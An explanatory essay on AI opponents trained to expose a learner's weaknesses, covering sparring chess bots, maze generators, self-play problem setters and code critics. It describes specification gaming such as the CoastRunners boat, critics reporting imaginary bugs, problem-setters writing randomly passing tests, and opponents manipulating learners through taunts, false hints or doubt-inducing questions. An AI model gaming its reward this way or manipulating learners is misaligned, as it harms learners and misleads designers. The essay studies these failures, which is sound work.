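# When opponents trained to expose a learner's weaknesses start manipulating the learner

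## Opponents rewarded for finding a learner's weaknesses

Some artificial opponents are built to help a person or another AI system improve. A chess program can play in a way that brings out a trainee's bad habits, and a language model can write problems that another language model tends to fail. The *learner* is the person or AI system whose weaknesses need to be found and fixed. The *opponent* looks for these weaknesses by playing against the learner, setting it problems, tutoring it or criticising its work. The *designer* chooses the opponent's reward and wants the learner to improve.

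The human model for such an opponent is the sparring partner, whom Herrmann (2026), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, describes as a friendly opponent who pushes trainees to their limits, avoids harming them and doesn't mind if they overtake him. Herrmann's literature search found 650 papers from the past decade, but only 16 discussed the link between AI and sparring in any depth, and he found no clear definition of the role. A boxing coach can choose a sparring partner by temperament, but the designer of an artificial one usually has to choose a numerical measure of whether it has found a weakness, and the opponent then behaves in ways that raise that measure.

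An opponent that earns a point for each of the learner's mistakes gains as much from causing a mistake as from revealing an existing weakness. Some ways of causing mistakes are manipulation (roughly, influence by trickery or pressure instead of by reasons or fair evidence).

### Four opponents

In chess the learner is a person, and most parts of a sparring program already exist. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero (2024) makes bots for odds games, in which the bot starts without one of its pieces. Its developers tuned them on games against an engine that emulates strong human play, and the knight-odds bot became much stronger. Salamone, a hobby programmer, wrote a program that picks moves to beat a model of a human player rated about 1900, whereas an ordinary engine looks for the objectively best moves. Playing White, it won all 100 games against that model in an average of 37 half-moves.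 Stockfish, a conventional engine, also won all 100 but took an average of 70 half-moves.

Both of these programs play to win, and neither teaches anybody. Maia, a chess model from the University of Toronto, is closer to a teacher because it predicts human moves, and its developers say it can identify a player's recurring mistakes. A program that combined this kind of prediction with the other two programs' kind of play, and was rewarded for the trainee's errors, would be a sparring program.

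A generator of training environments does a similar job for an AI learner. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a learner to find its way through mazes while another program placed the walls and the goal. If the maze-builder is rewarded simply when the learner does badly, it can wall off the goal, which guarantees failure but teaches the learner nothing. Dennis and colleagues instead rewarded the builder for *regret*, the best return achievable in a maze minus the return the learner got. Regret is zero in an impossible maze because even the best player gets nothing.

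Language models can also train by setting problems for themselves, which is a form of self-play. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write programming puzzles in one role and solve them in another, with a Python interpreter checking the answers. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to real codebases. In one role, the model plants a bug and weakens the tests that would have caught it. In the other, it tries to fix the bug, with the missing tests as its only description of what the code should do. In both systems, the problem-setter is rewarded most for problems that the solver rarely but sometimes solves.

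Some opponents critique written work. The critic in *RLAC* (2025), a method for training text generators, reads a four-sentence biography written by another model and has to name the sentence with the most clearly checkable factual error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used human ratings of a model's critiques to train it to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded their critic when a code-writing model produced a corrected program after reading the criticism.

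### From improvement to a number

Most of these opponents are trained by *reinforcement learning*. A program tries actions and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to make the actions that brought more reward more likely. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one attempt at a task, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. Nothing in this procedure refers to the designer's purpose in writing the reward.

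That gap allows *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. A person would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way rather than for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

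OpenAI's developers didn't intend the boat to circle, and had assumed that the score would reflect the race. They explain that people who can't easily write down what they want fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies". Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning algorithm can be more dangerous, because it may find a loophole that a worse one would have missed.

A learner's improvement is slow to show and hard to attribute, which makes it difficult for a designer to reward an opponent for it. If a trainee plays better in June than in May, the cause may be the sparring program, a book, or a good night's sleep. But the designer has to reward the opponent after every game, or thousands of times an hour if the opponent is a program training another program.

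*Absolute Zero* makes this substitution openly. Zhao and colleagues first define the problem-setter's reward as the model's expected improvement after training on the problem. To measure that directly, they would have to train on each candidate problem and test the model afterwards. Instead, they compute how often the model currently solves the problem. The reasoning is sensible, since a problem the model always or never solves has little to teach it, but the reward now depends on the model's current failure rate rather than on how much it would improve.

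Four proxies of this sort will matter, and each fits on a line.

- Errors induced: E = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, where eᵢ is 1 if the learner errs in the i-th situation and 0 if not.
- Regret: R = U* − U, where U is the learner's return and U* the best return achievable in the same situation. Since U* is seldom available, Dennis and colleagues put a second agent in the maze and use its return.
- Problems failed: F = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and F = 0 if s is 0 or 1. Here s is the *solve rate*, the share of the learner's attempts at a problem that succeed. This is Zhao and colleagues' version; Wei and colleagues use a steeper one, with a penalty at both ends.
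- Corrections made: C = the number of answers with S₀ = 0 and S₁ = 1, where S₀ is 1 if the learner's answer was right before the criticism and S₁ is 1 if it was right afterwards.

The notation in the last line comes from *ReCrit* (2026). Its reward also includes a penalty for turning a right answer wrong, which a count of corrections alone omits.

The designer's aim would look more like V(later, unaided) − V(now), where V is how well the learner performs under fair conditions. None of the four lines includes such a term. It would have been useless in Xie and colleagues' set-up, because the code-writing model stays fixed while the critic trains, so its unaided performance can't improve. They wanted better programs, and the proxy fits that aim closely, but it fits less well when the hope is that the code-writing model will stop needing the critic.

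Proxy rewards often still work. Dennis and colleagues trained learners on mazes designed by an opponent rewarded for regret, and these learners coped better with unfamiliar mazes than learners trained on random mazes or on mazes built only to defeat them. Even when a reward can be earned dishonestly, an opponent may earn it honestly, particularly if it is too weak to find the dishonest way.

### What an opponent can change

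Take the plainest of the proxies, the count of errors. If a session contains n situations of various types, the expected count is

E = n × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of situations that belong to type 1, q₁ is the chance that a situation of that type ends in a recorded error, and so on through the types. With n fixed, an opponent that earns more as E rises has four things to work on:

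1. the situations the learner meets, which set the shares p;
2. the information the learner gets about a situation, which affects how often it errs there;
3. the learner's internal state, which also affects how often it errs, and can do so in every type of situation at once;
4. the marking, which decides what goes into the record as an error.

Coaches routinely choose situations to suit a pupil's weaknesses, for example by setting more positions that contain a tactic the pupil misses. Programs do something similar, though not in order to teach. The chess site Lichess describes the Leela odds bots as constantly trying to exploit human play, and gives the example of a bot that avoids exchanging pieces even when this worsens its own position by the standards of perfect play. Exchanges simplify the game, which helps the human, who started with an extra piece. By avoiding them, the bot gets the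 kind of position in which people make mistakes.

The clearest case of an opponent manipulating the information a learner receives involves an AI learner. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a simulated football match in which the goalkeeper drops to the ground and wiggles its legs instead of trying to block the shot. The striker does an odd sideways dance, stamps its feet and falls over. The goalkeeper's strange behavior makes the striker's play collapse without making the shot harder in the usual sense. With a human learner, the same approach would include false hints and misleading remarks about the position.

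Internal state is whatever the learner brings to the next decision apart from the situation and the information about it. For a person, this includes composure, confidence and tiredness. An AI learner has no obvious counterpart to a bad mood, but it does carry forward things such as the earlier part of a conversation or the parameters that training has changed. An opponent needs very little skill at the task itself to influence internal state. For example, a chess program that plays mediocre moves can still unsettle a person by sending insults between them.

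How vulnerable the marking is depends on who or what does it. In chess, the marking is beyond dispute when six or fewer pieces remain, because computers have already produced tables giving the result of best play for every such position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses those tables to count human mistakes exactly. For most other positions no exact answer is available, so "error" means a move that some engine rates badly.

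Written criticism is much more vulnerable to false claims. McAleese and colleagues warn that the people who rate critiques may struggle to check an obscure claim, so they might accept a bug that doesn't exist. Their critics did report imaginary bugs, and longer critiques were more likely to contain them. Software tests can be even less reliable. Wei and colleagues point out that a problem-setter that writes its own tests could write one that passes or fails at random. If that test passed around 20 percent of the time, the problem-setter would collect close to its highest possible reward whatever the solver did, and the solver would learn nothing. They describe this as a theoretical possibility and do not report that their model did it.

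The last two levers can also be the same one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every objective has a physical form, perhaps as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world may be able to alter it. They call this reward tampering. If a tutor's reward depends on what its pupils think of it, the tutor can change how it is marked by influencing their state of mind.

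### An invented chess trainee

This example and its numbers are invented. A trainee plays against a sparring program that earns one point for each error the trainee makes. Each session has 20 critical positions, where the choice of move matters a good deal, and a reliable engine marks each of the trainee's choices right or wrong.

The trainee has a real weakness with knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once and the other side can usually save only one. When calm, the trainee errs in 40 percent of the positions where a knight fork is decisive and in 10 percent of the others.

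The program can raise its score in two ways. It can steer the game towards forks, which make up 10 percent of critical positions in ordinary play and 60 percent when it steers. It can also taunt the trainee through the chat window, which adds 25 percentage points to the trainee's error rate in every position.

| | Knight-fork positions | Other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critical positions, ordinary play | 10% | 90% |
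| Share of critical positions, with steering | 60% | 40% |
| Error rate, calm | 40% | 10% |
| Error rate, after taunting | 65% | 35% |

The taunts contain no information about the board, and the program has no access to the marking engine. Steering therefore changes only the mix of positions, and taunting changes only how the trainee plays them. Real people would be less consistent, and a few might play better when angry.

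## The difference between exposing a weakness and manufacturing a mistake

When the sparring program steers the invented trainee towards knight forks, the extra errors are evidence of something about the trainee's chess, whereas extra errors after a taunt are mostly evidence that the trainee dislikes insults.

An *exposed weakness* is an error that shows a fault the learner already had and would show again under fair conditions. A *manufactured mistake* is an error that happens only because of what the opponent did to the learner, the task or the marking. Some errors are neither, such as an occasional slip by a strong chess player who leaves a queen undefended in a quiet game once a year.

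Single errors are hard to sort. After taunts the trainee errs in 65 of every 100 fork positions, and would have erred in about 40 of them anyway. The taunts account for the other 25, but nothing in the games shows which 25 they are. The distinction is therefore clearest as a difference between two rates:

M(x) = q(x, opponent) − q(x, neutral)

Here q(x, opponent) is the chance that the learner errs in situation x with the given opponent, and q(x, neutral) is the chance with a neutral opponent, which presents the same situation and does nothing else to the learner. M is the manufactured part. Showing the learner x more often doesn't change M, so steering towards forks doesn't count as manufacturing. But the formula doesn't specify what belongs to the situation. For example, errors the learner makes when hurried by a ticking clock are the learner's own if the clock is part of x, but manufactured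 if the opponent added it.

A designer rarely knows both rates and would like some simpler sign to go by. Four criteria suggest themselves:

- *prior disposition*: the learner was disposed to make the error before the opponent acted;
- *answerability*: the learner had enough information to respond correctly;
- *recurrence*: the learner makes the error again with a neutral opponent;
- *fair influence*: the opponent influenced the learner through evidence and reasons, without pressure or falsehood.

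### Prior disposition

American criminal law has used a version of this criterion for decades. If officers induced a crime, the defendant can plead entrapment, and the prosecution must then prove that he was disposed to commit it before they first approached him. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a Nebraska farmer convicted of receiving child pornography by post. He had earlier bought two magazines of nude photographs that were legal at the time. For more than two years afterwards, two government agencies wrote to him through five fictitious organisations and an invented pen pal. Some of the letters attacked censorship and championed sexual freedom.

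The justices overturned the conviction by five votes to four. They accepted that the farmer was disposed to break the law by the time he placed his order, but the prosecution hadn't shown that this disposition was independent of 26 months of government attention. They added that an entrapment defence would probably have failed if he had promptly accepted a plain offer, because prompt acceptance is good evidence of a disposition to break the law.

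The amount of pressure it takes to produce an error is evidence about the learner. A chess trainee who misses a fork at the first quiet opportunity probably has trouble with forks, but one who misses it only after repeated insults may not. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2017), in *The Concept of Entrapment*, make the same point about crime: the more inducement a person needs, the weaker the case that he was predisposed. They also distinguish giving someone an opportunity from encouraging them to take it, and count only encouragement as entrapment. Leaving a wallet on the pavement gives an opportunity, while adding "You could steal that!" is encouragement. Similarly, a program that steers the game towards a fork gives the trainee an opportunity to make a mistake. If it also writes "your rook is perfectly safe there", it is encouraging the mistake.

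Taken literally, the criterion of prior disposition would permit taunts, which is where it fails. Nearly everyone is disposed to play worse when insulted, and the trainee had that disposition before the program sent any taunts. The justices faced a similar problem with the farmer's earlier purchase, which showed at most a general inclination toward many acts, some of them legal. A disposition has to be fairly specific before we can infer much from it about the error in question.

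It is also hard to find out what anyone's dispositions are. The obvious method is to test for them. By this method, a glass counts as disposed to break when struck if it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who imagined a device called an electro-fink. The device is attached to a dead wire, detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire, and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so it passes the test for being live even though it is dead until the moment of the test. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* states the general pattern that the test itself can give a thing the disposition being tested for, quickly enough for the thing to show it at once.

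A taunting opponent works like Martin's electro-fink, since it causes shaky play by looking for it. The device can also run in reverse and kill a live wire at the moment of contact. A tutor who says "watch out for the knight" while setting a fork problem does the same, hiding a real weakness. In Lewis's example, a foam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates foam hears it, rushes over and tears the dish apart. The dish breaks when struck, but nobody would call it fragile. Bad marking likewise produces errors that don't reflect a weakness in the learner. Software tests that fail at random, which Wei and colleagues worried about, would be an example.

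Lewis handles the wire by asking what would happen if it kept, for long enough, the internal property it had before the test. A designer can come close to doing this with an AI learner by restoring the parameters saved before the session and clearing the conversation, but it's impossible with a person. The philosophers Choi and Gundersen deny that the wire is a counterexample. They hold that the wire with the device attached *is* disposed to conduct when touched, but that it lacks the disposition to conduct when touched without such a device nearby.

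Philosophers still argue about which view is right, partly because they disagree on whether a thing's dispositions can depend on its surroundings. Choi and Gundersen's way of talking is more practical for a designer because it treats "disposed to miss forks when insulted" and "disposed to miss forks when left in peace" as separate dispositions, so someone has to decide which one the training is for.

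### Answerability

Answerability rules out mazes whose goal is walled off and questions that omit a necessary fact. It also needs a standard of competence, because a correct response may exist but be too hard to find in practice. In some six-piece chess positions, everything relevant is on the board, but the winning move depends on a sequence far too long for any human to calculate.

Entrapment law has a comparable standard, the objective test, which depends on whether a hypothetical law-abiding person would have given in to the same inducement. Hill and colleagues point out that this person should be someone of roughly average virtue, not a paragon. For learners, the question is whether a competent person at about the learner's level would have had a decent chance of avoiding the mistake with the same information.

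Even an answerable item can test the wrong thing. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, analysed this problem in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). A *construct* is the ability a test is meant to measure, and *construct-irrelevant difficulty* arises when something outside that ability makes the task harder for some people. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading. Every question has a findable answer, but poor readers get scores that understate what they know. An opponent that earns a point for each of the learner's failures could exploit this by hiding simple problems in wordy prose. The errors would recur even with a neutral opponent, since the prose is part of the problem.

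Messick admits that people disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might seem irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the American mathematics teachers' council made it part of a broader ability called mathematical power. Taunts also pass the answerability criterion, because a player who stays calm can still see the fork on the board. The order of fair items can pass it too, as in an experiment where people had to press a key at some signals and hold back at others.

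AI researchers already apply this criterion when they build *adversarial datasets*, collections of questions that people write to make a model fail. *Dynabench* (2021) presents a web platform where people write examples against current models, and it measures a model's ability by how often they fool it. The platform's first four tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding answers in a passage, classifying sentiment and detecting hate speech. A writer can fool the model honestly, or by writing an ambiguous question and labeling the wrong answer as correct. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes software for adding new tasks, therefore shows one screen for writing examples and another for validating them.

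As a hypothetical example of such a check, suppose three other people answer each question that fooled the model, and the designer keeps the question if at least two of them give the expected answer. If each person gives the expected answer 80 percent of the time when the question is sound and 20 percent of the time when it's broken, the check keeps about 90 percent of the sound questions and 10 percent of the broken ones.

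| Of 100 questions that fooled the model | Sound questions kept | Broken questions kept | Broken share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sound, 50 broken | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 10 sound, 90 broken | 9 | 9 | about half |

The check that works well on honest writers does badly against a writer who has found that broken questions are the easiest way to fool a model. A trained opponent would learn to write broken questions if, even after the check, they earned more reward per attempt than valid ones.

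Checking items one at a time also doesn't show whether a dataset as a whole is harder for models than for people. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes AdvScore, a measure based on answers from both. A dataset scores well if people outperform models on it and its questions distinguish stronger answerers from weaker ones. AdvQA, which the researchers built themselves, scored highest, at 0.31. People also outperformed models on TrickMe, but its questions distinguished less well between stronger and weaker answerers. Models tended to do better than people on a third dataset, Bamboogle, so it failed as an adversarial benchmark.

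Many datasets don't include human scores to compare with the model's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that most Dynabench tasks did not report human performance at the time. It also warns that writers may concentrate on a few quirks of the model they are testing, and that a large number of adversarial examples may give rare cases too much weight. Even when a question is answerable and reveals a real fault, that fault may rarely matter.

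### Recurrence

The most direct way to check whether an opponent caused a mistake is to repeat the situation without the opponent. If a trainee plays a bad chess move after being taunted, a quiet engine can present the same position. If the trainee now finds the right move, the taunt probably caused the mistake. The same test can detect the effect of a false hint, provided that the trainee no longer believes it.

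One repetition isn't much evidence, because the calm trainee errs in 40 percent of fork positions, so a real weakness fails to recur 60 percent of the time. Three fresh attempts raise the chance of at least one error to 78 percent (1 − 0.6³), but only to 27 percent (1 − 0.9³) in positions where the trainee errs 10 percent of the time. The repetitions also have to be similar rather than identical, because a person remembers positions. If the trainee has since learned from the mistake, a real weakness will look like a manufactured one.

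The criterion fails when the opponent does lasting damage. Suppose a tutor convinces a pupil that a knight at the edge of the board can't fork anything. The pupil will go on missing those forks against later opponents, even neutral ones, and a designer who tests only afterwards will wrongly conclude that the tutor has found a weakness. The farmer in the Supreme Court case was in a similar position by the time he ordered the magazine. The designer therefore has to test the learner as it was before the opponent influenced it, which again is feasible for an AI system with saved parameters and very hard for a person.

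Checking whether a mistake recurs against a neutral opponent can also rule out a real weakness. The simulated striker that failed when the goalkeeper lay down and wiggled its legs would presumably have played normally against an ordinary goalkeeper. Whether that failure is a fault worth fixing depends on which opponents the striker will face. A neutral opponent is the wrong comparison if anybody might try the trick in a real match.

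Hill and colleagues reject the condition that entrapment requires a target who would not have committed the crime without the agent. They imagine a seasoned criminal who was about to recruit the same target but fled when he saw the undercover agent coming. The target would have committed the crime anyway, but they hold that the agent still entrapped him because the agent's words actually influenced him. A designer has reason to take the opposite view, because the designer is choosing what the trainee should practise next, while a court is judging one past act. If the trainee would have missed the fork anyway, the trainee needs practice with forks, even if a taunt caused the miss this time.

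### Fair influence and manipulation

To apply the last criterion, a designer has to say which ways of influencing a learner are unfair. Most of these are forms of manipulation, which philosophers have found hard to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; major revision March 2026) sorts the main accounts into three families.

- Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, often because the target doesn't notice the influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation in this spirit, as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user. This fits a misleading hint but not nagging or a guilt trip, which are hard to miss.
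- Others treat it as trickery that gives the target a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or some other faulty state of mind. This covers undeserved guilt but not plain nagging.
- Others again treat it as pressure that falls short of coercion. This covers nagging and leaves out pure misdirection.

The working definition so far, influence by trickery or pressure, combines two of these. It covers more cases than either alone, but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. The philosopher Robert Noggle has suggested that both work by inducing a mistake. The victim of trickery adopts a faulty state of mind, and the victim of pressure acts against their better judgement. Read literally, his account makes every opponent that earns points for errors suspect, even one that sets an ordinary chess trap, so it can't distinguish exposing a weakness from manufacturing a mistake.

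The fair-influence criterion deals well with a convincing lie about the position. Prior disposition and answerability wouldn't exclude the resulting error, because the trainee may always have been inclined to trust advice and the right move was on the board throughout. True remarks are harder to deal with. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping somebody off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. A sparring program could similarly try to rattle the trainee by mentioning, just before each critical position, that they have already missed four forks today, even though the remark is true and relevant.

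These definitions were mostly written with people in mind, and many require the manipulator to intend something. Hill and colleagues' definition of entrapment also requires intent. The agent plans the act, persuades or incites the target to commit it, and intends for somebody to be able to trace it to the target and prosecute or expose them. Carroll and colleagues break manipulation by AI systems into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and a trained opponent can satisfy most of these without intending anything in the human sense.

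An *incentive* exists when influencing someone would raise the system's reward during training. If the program earns a point per error and taunts cause errors, the incentive exists even if the program never discovers it. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, and a program with random settings could send an effective taunt by accident.

*Covertness* depends on what the learner knows. The trainee sees every taunt but may not know that the program earns a point when one works. Asking people what they noticed is unreliable because the question itself can prompt them to say they noticed something. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness, and they class open influence as persuasion if the person agrees to it and as coercion if not. Calling a chess program's insult coercion seems odd, which is a reason to keep pressure in the definition.

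*Harm* depends on how the person would have fared otherwise, which is open to dispute because people change anyway and many influences do them good. Some researchers try to avoid the dispute by treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues reply that a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn is supposed to change what students believe. A student can also consent to that influence.

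That leaves *intent*, which Carroll and colleagues define without any claim about minds. A system has intent if we can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure this, but Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. A designer could retrain the sparring program with a simulated trainee that ignores insults. If the taunts disappear, the original program was sending them because they caused errors. If they stay, they may be left over from its training text.

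The encyclopedia lists several views on whether an algorithm without human-like intentions can manipulate. Some say it can, because manipulation needs no intention, while others reserve the word for people and call what the algorithm does "manipulation-like". On the view most useful here, the designer is at fault for taking too little care to keep the system from influencing people in manipulative ways. Using a reward that counts errors regardless of their cause is a good example.

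### Hard cases

The criteria disagree most about familiar tactics from games and classrooms.

| Case | Prior disposition | Answerability | Recurrence | Fair influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap in chess | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the same position | Yes |
| Bluff in poker | Yes | Only over many hands | Only if the neutral opponent bluffs | No |
| Trick question | Usually | Depends on the wording | Yes, whoever asks it | Doubtful |
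| Short time limit | Yes | If a competent player could manage | Not with more time | No |
| Fatigue | Yes, as in everyone | Yes | Not after a rest | No, if the opponent causes it |
| "Are you sure?" after a right answer | Sometimes | Yes | Only if the neutral opponent asks too | Depends when else it asks |

In a typical chess trap, a player leaves a pawn that looks free, but taking it loses a piece. A trainee who takes it falsely believes the pawn is free, but nobody has lied, and the trainee could have found the refutation in the position. A good sparring program should set traps of this kind.

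Bluffing is deceptive, but a poker coach who never bluffed would be close to useless. The trainee can't tell what the coach holds in any one hand, but can learn how often to call. If the coach bets the size of the pot on the final round of betting, a call risks one unit to win two, so calling is profitable when more than a third of such bets are bluffs. A trainee who always folds has a real weakness, and only a coach who bluffs can expose it. Feints in boxing and football are similar. Where deception is part of the skill, the neutral opponent has to deceive too, at about the rate the trainee will meet elsewhere.

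Some trick questions expose a real weakness. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. The mistake shows real inattention, and they would make it no matter who asked. That inattention should worry a proofreader, but it is irrelevant to a biology teacher marking a test on reproduction.

Whether time limits and fatigue expose a weakness or manufacture a mistake also depends on the purpose of the training. A player preparing for fast games needs to practise fast, and one preparing for a long tournament may need to practise tired. But a program that prolongs a session because tired players make more mistakes is wearing the trainee down. The philosopher Michael Cholbi describes a related effect, in which people whose resistance to temptation has worn out form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

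The most awkward case is a tutor who asks "are you sure?" after a right answer. The question is harmless in itself, but what it conveys depends on when else the tutor asks it. Suppose a pupil gets 70 percent of answers right, and an honest tutor asks the question after 90 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. Out of 100 answers, the tutor questions 27 wrong ones and 7 right ones. A questioned answer is therefore right only 7 times in 34, or about 21 percent of the time, so a sensible pupil thinks again.

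Pupils often take a tutor's questioning as a hint that their answer is wrong, and a tutor who gains from their errors can exploit this by questioning right answers. If the pupil switches, the error comes from reasonable trust in the tutor, and the encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics includes making someone doubt their own judgement. A tutor who questions every answer gives no hint about whether it is right, so a pupil who still switches probably had a shaky grasp of the answer. A transcript of a single exchange would not be enough to distinguish these tutors.

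Philosophers largely agree that deception is fair in competitive games, so someone might object that these concerns are too scrupulous. The encyclopedia lists misdirection in games and athletic contests as manipulation that may not be wrong at all. A rival in a match owes the trainee nothing beyond keeping to the rules, and a trainee who can't cope with rivals has something to learn.

A sparring partner serves a different purpose from a rival. A rival only needs the error to happen, but a coach also needs to know why it happened to plan the next lesson. If the sparring partner mixes taunts with forks, the player looks bad at everything on the record, and the coach doesn't know what to teach. Patricia Greenspan, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. By that standard, the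 taunts would be wrong because a trainee who signs up for help with tactics hasn't agreed to abuse.

The reply doesn't rule out deception or even insults in training. A poker player may want to practise against opponents who talk at the table, and can ask for them. The case is weaker in chess, because the laws of the game forbid players to distract or annoy their opponents. If a trainee asks for provocation, the program should record errors made under it separately from other errors.

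### Which criteria a reward could include

Answerability is usually the easiest to measure, because the designer can check an item once and reuse the result. An engine can check a chess position, and a few people can check a written question. The second agent in Dennis and colleagues' mazes provides a similar check, since its success proves that a maze has a solution.

Checking whether an error recurs takes a few more attempts. This is manageable with an AI learner, because the designer can restore a saved copy and present the item again without the opponent's messages. With people, each retest uses up time and patience, so the designer could instead retest a random tenth of the errors and give the opponent ten points for each one that recurs. The average reward would be the same as if every error were retested for one point each, but it would be noisier.

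A learner's old games may be enough to estimate their prior disposition to err, as an error rate for each type of position, before the opponent starts. An opponent rewarded according to those rates gains by steering the learner into positions where the rate is high, and gains nothing by taunting. But the estimates go out of date as the learner improves, and the opponent would then keep drilling weaknesses the learner no longer has.

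Fair influence takes the most work to check, because somebody has to read what the opponent sent and judge it, and judges would disagree about remarks that are true but unsettling. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* treats changes in people's beliefs as a measurable effect of manipulation, following an earlier finding that agents with hidden incentives can shift beliefs during everyday advice conversations. Honest teaching also changes beliefs, so scoring by belief change alone would penalise good tutors along with bad ones.

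Removing the means of unfair influence is often easier than measuring it. Carroll and colleagues mention restricting a system's actions as one way to remove an incentive. For example, a sparring program without a chat window can't taunt the learner. Restricting messages is harder for tutors and critics, because they need them to help the learner.

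## Rewarding the errors an opponent induces

Suppose the chess program from the invented example earns points only for the trainee's errors, one point for each. The expected number of errors in a session of 20 critical positions is 20 times the average error rate, weighted by the share of each kind of position. For ordinary play, it is 20 × (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 2.6. The same calculation gives the other three totals.

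| Expected errors per session | No taunts | Taunts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix of positions | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Steering towards forks | 5.6 | 10.6 |

Steering adds 3 errors to a session and taunting adds 5. The program therefore gets more reward for taunting than for steering, and the most for doing both, in which case 5 of the 10.6 errors are manufactured. A designer who looks only at the total will see about four times as many errors as in ordinary play and may conclude that the program has found a serious weakness.

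The same comparison works for any weak spot. Let p be the weak spot's share of positions in ordinary play and p′ its share after steering. Let a be the learner's error rate in the weak spot and b the rate everywhere else. Steering then adds (p′ − p) × (a − b) errors per position. A disturbance that raises the error rate by d in every position adds d, so it earns more than steering whenever

d > (p′ − p) × (a − b)

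In the example, d is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. The right-hand side is usually small because it multiplies two fractions. Steering earns more reward than taunting only if the learner has one severe weakness and the opponent can lead the learner into it repeatedly. With this trainee, the program would have to create forks in more than 93 percent of the critical positions for steering to earn more.

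Successful training widens taunting's advantage over steering. If the trainee practises forks until their error rate on them falls from 40 to 20 percent, steering adds only 1 error to a session, while taunting still adds 5. Taunting is probably also easier for a training algorithm to discover, because it has an effect in all 20 positions, whereas a program that steers has to learn which positions trouble the trainee and how to reach them.

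The condition applies equally to a shorter clock, a longer session or anything else that makes a learner worse across the board.

### Programs that set traps

An opponent that can only move pieces has to rely on the position to induce errors. The Leela odds bots, which start a game without one or more of their pieces, show how effective this can be. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes how they search for moves.

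Engines of this type look ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time and concentrating on the moves that have looked best so far. An ordinary search does this for both players, so a longer search predicts better replies from the opponent. This hurts a bot playing without a queen, because it prepares for replies that its human opponent would never find. Joshi reports that more searching used to improve the bots' play in odds games only up to a point, after which it made their play worse.

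His remedy is to stop improving the imagined opponent. Once the search has visited a position with the opponent to move a set number of times, N, it fixes the chance of each reply:

chance of a reply = visits to that reply among the first N ÷ N

Suppose N is 5, and three of the first five visits went to one reply and two to another. From then on, the search assumes the opponent will choose the first reply 60 percent of the time, even if deeper search shows that it loses a rook. The bot still searches its own moves as deeply as it can, so it heads for positions where the obvious reply is wrong.

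Joshi tested both methods with the bot a queen down against a fixed opponent. When the search examined 800 positions per move, the ordinary method won 35 percent of the time and the new one 58 percent. With 20,000 positions per move, the ordinary method fell to 25 percent and the new one rose to 82 percent. Against people online, the new method added about 150 points to the bot's Elo rating, roughly the gap at which the stronger player scores 70 percent.

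Even very strong players struggle against these bots. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost a blitz match 14 to 2 to a bot missing a knight, then lost 9.5 to 4.5 to one missing a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a project member offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games against a bot that gives up its queen for a knight.

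The errors these bots cause expose weaknesses, as ordinary chess traps do. Joshi suggests using the method to generate puzzles by collecting positions that a shallow search misjudges and a deeper one gets right. Changing the two depths would change the difficulty. A coach could use such puzzles, although Joshi measured how often the bots win, not whether anybody plays better after losing to them.

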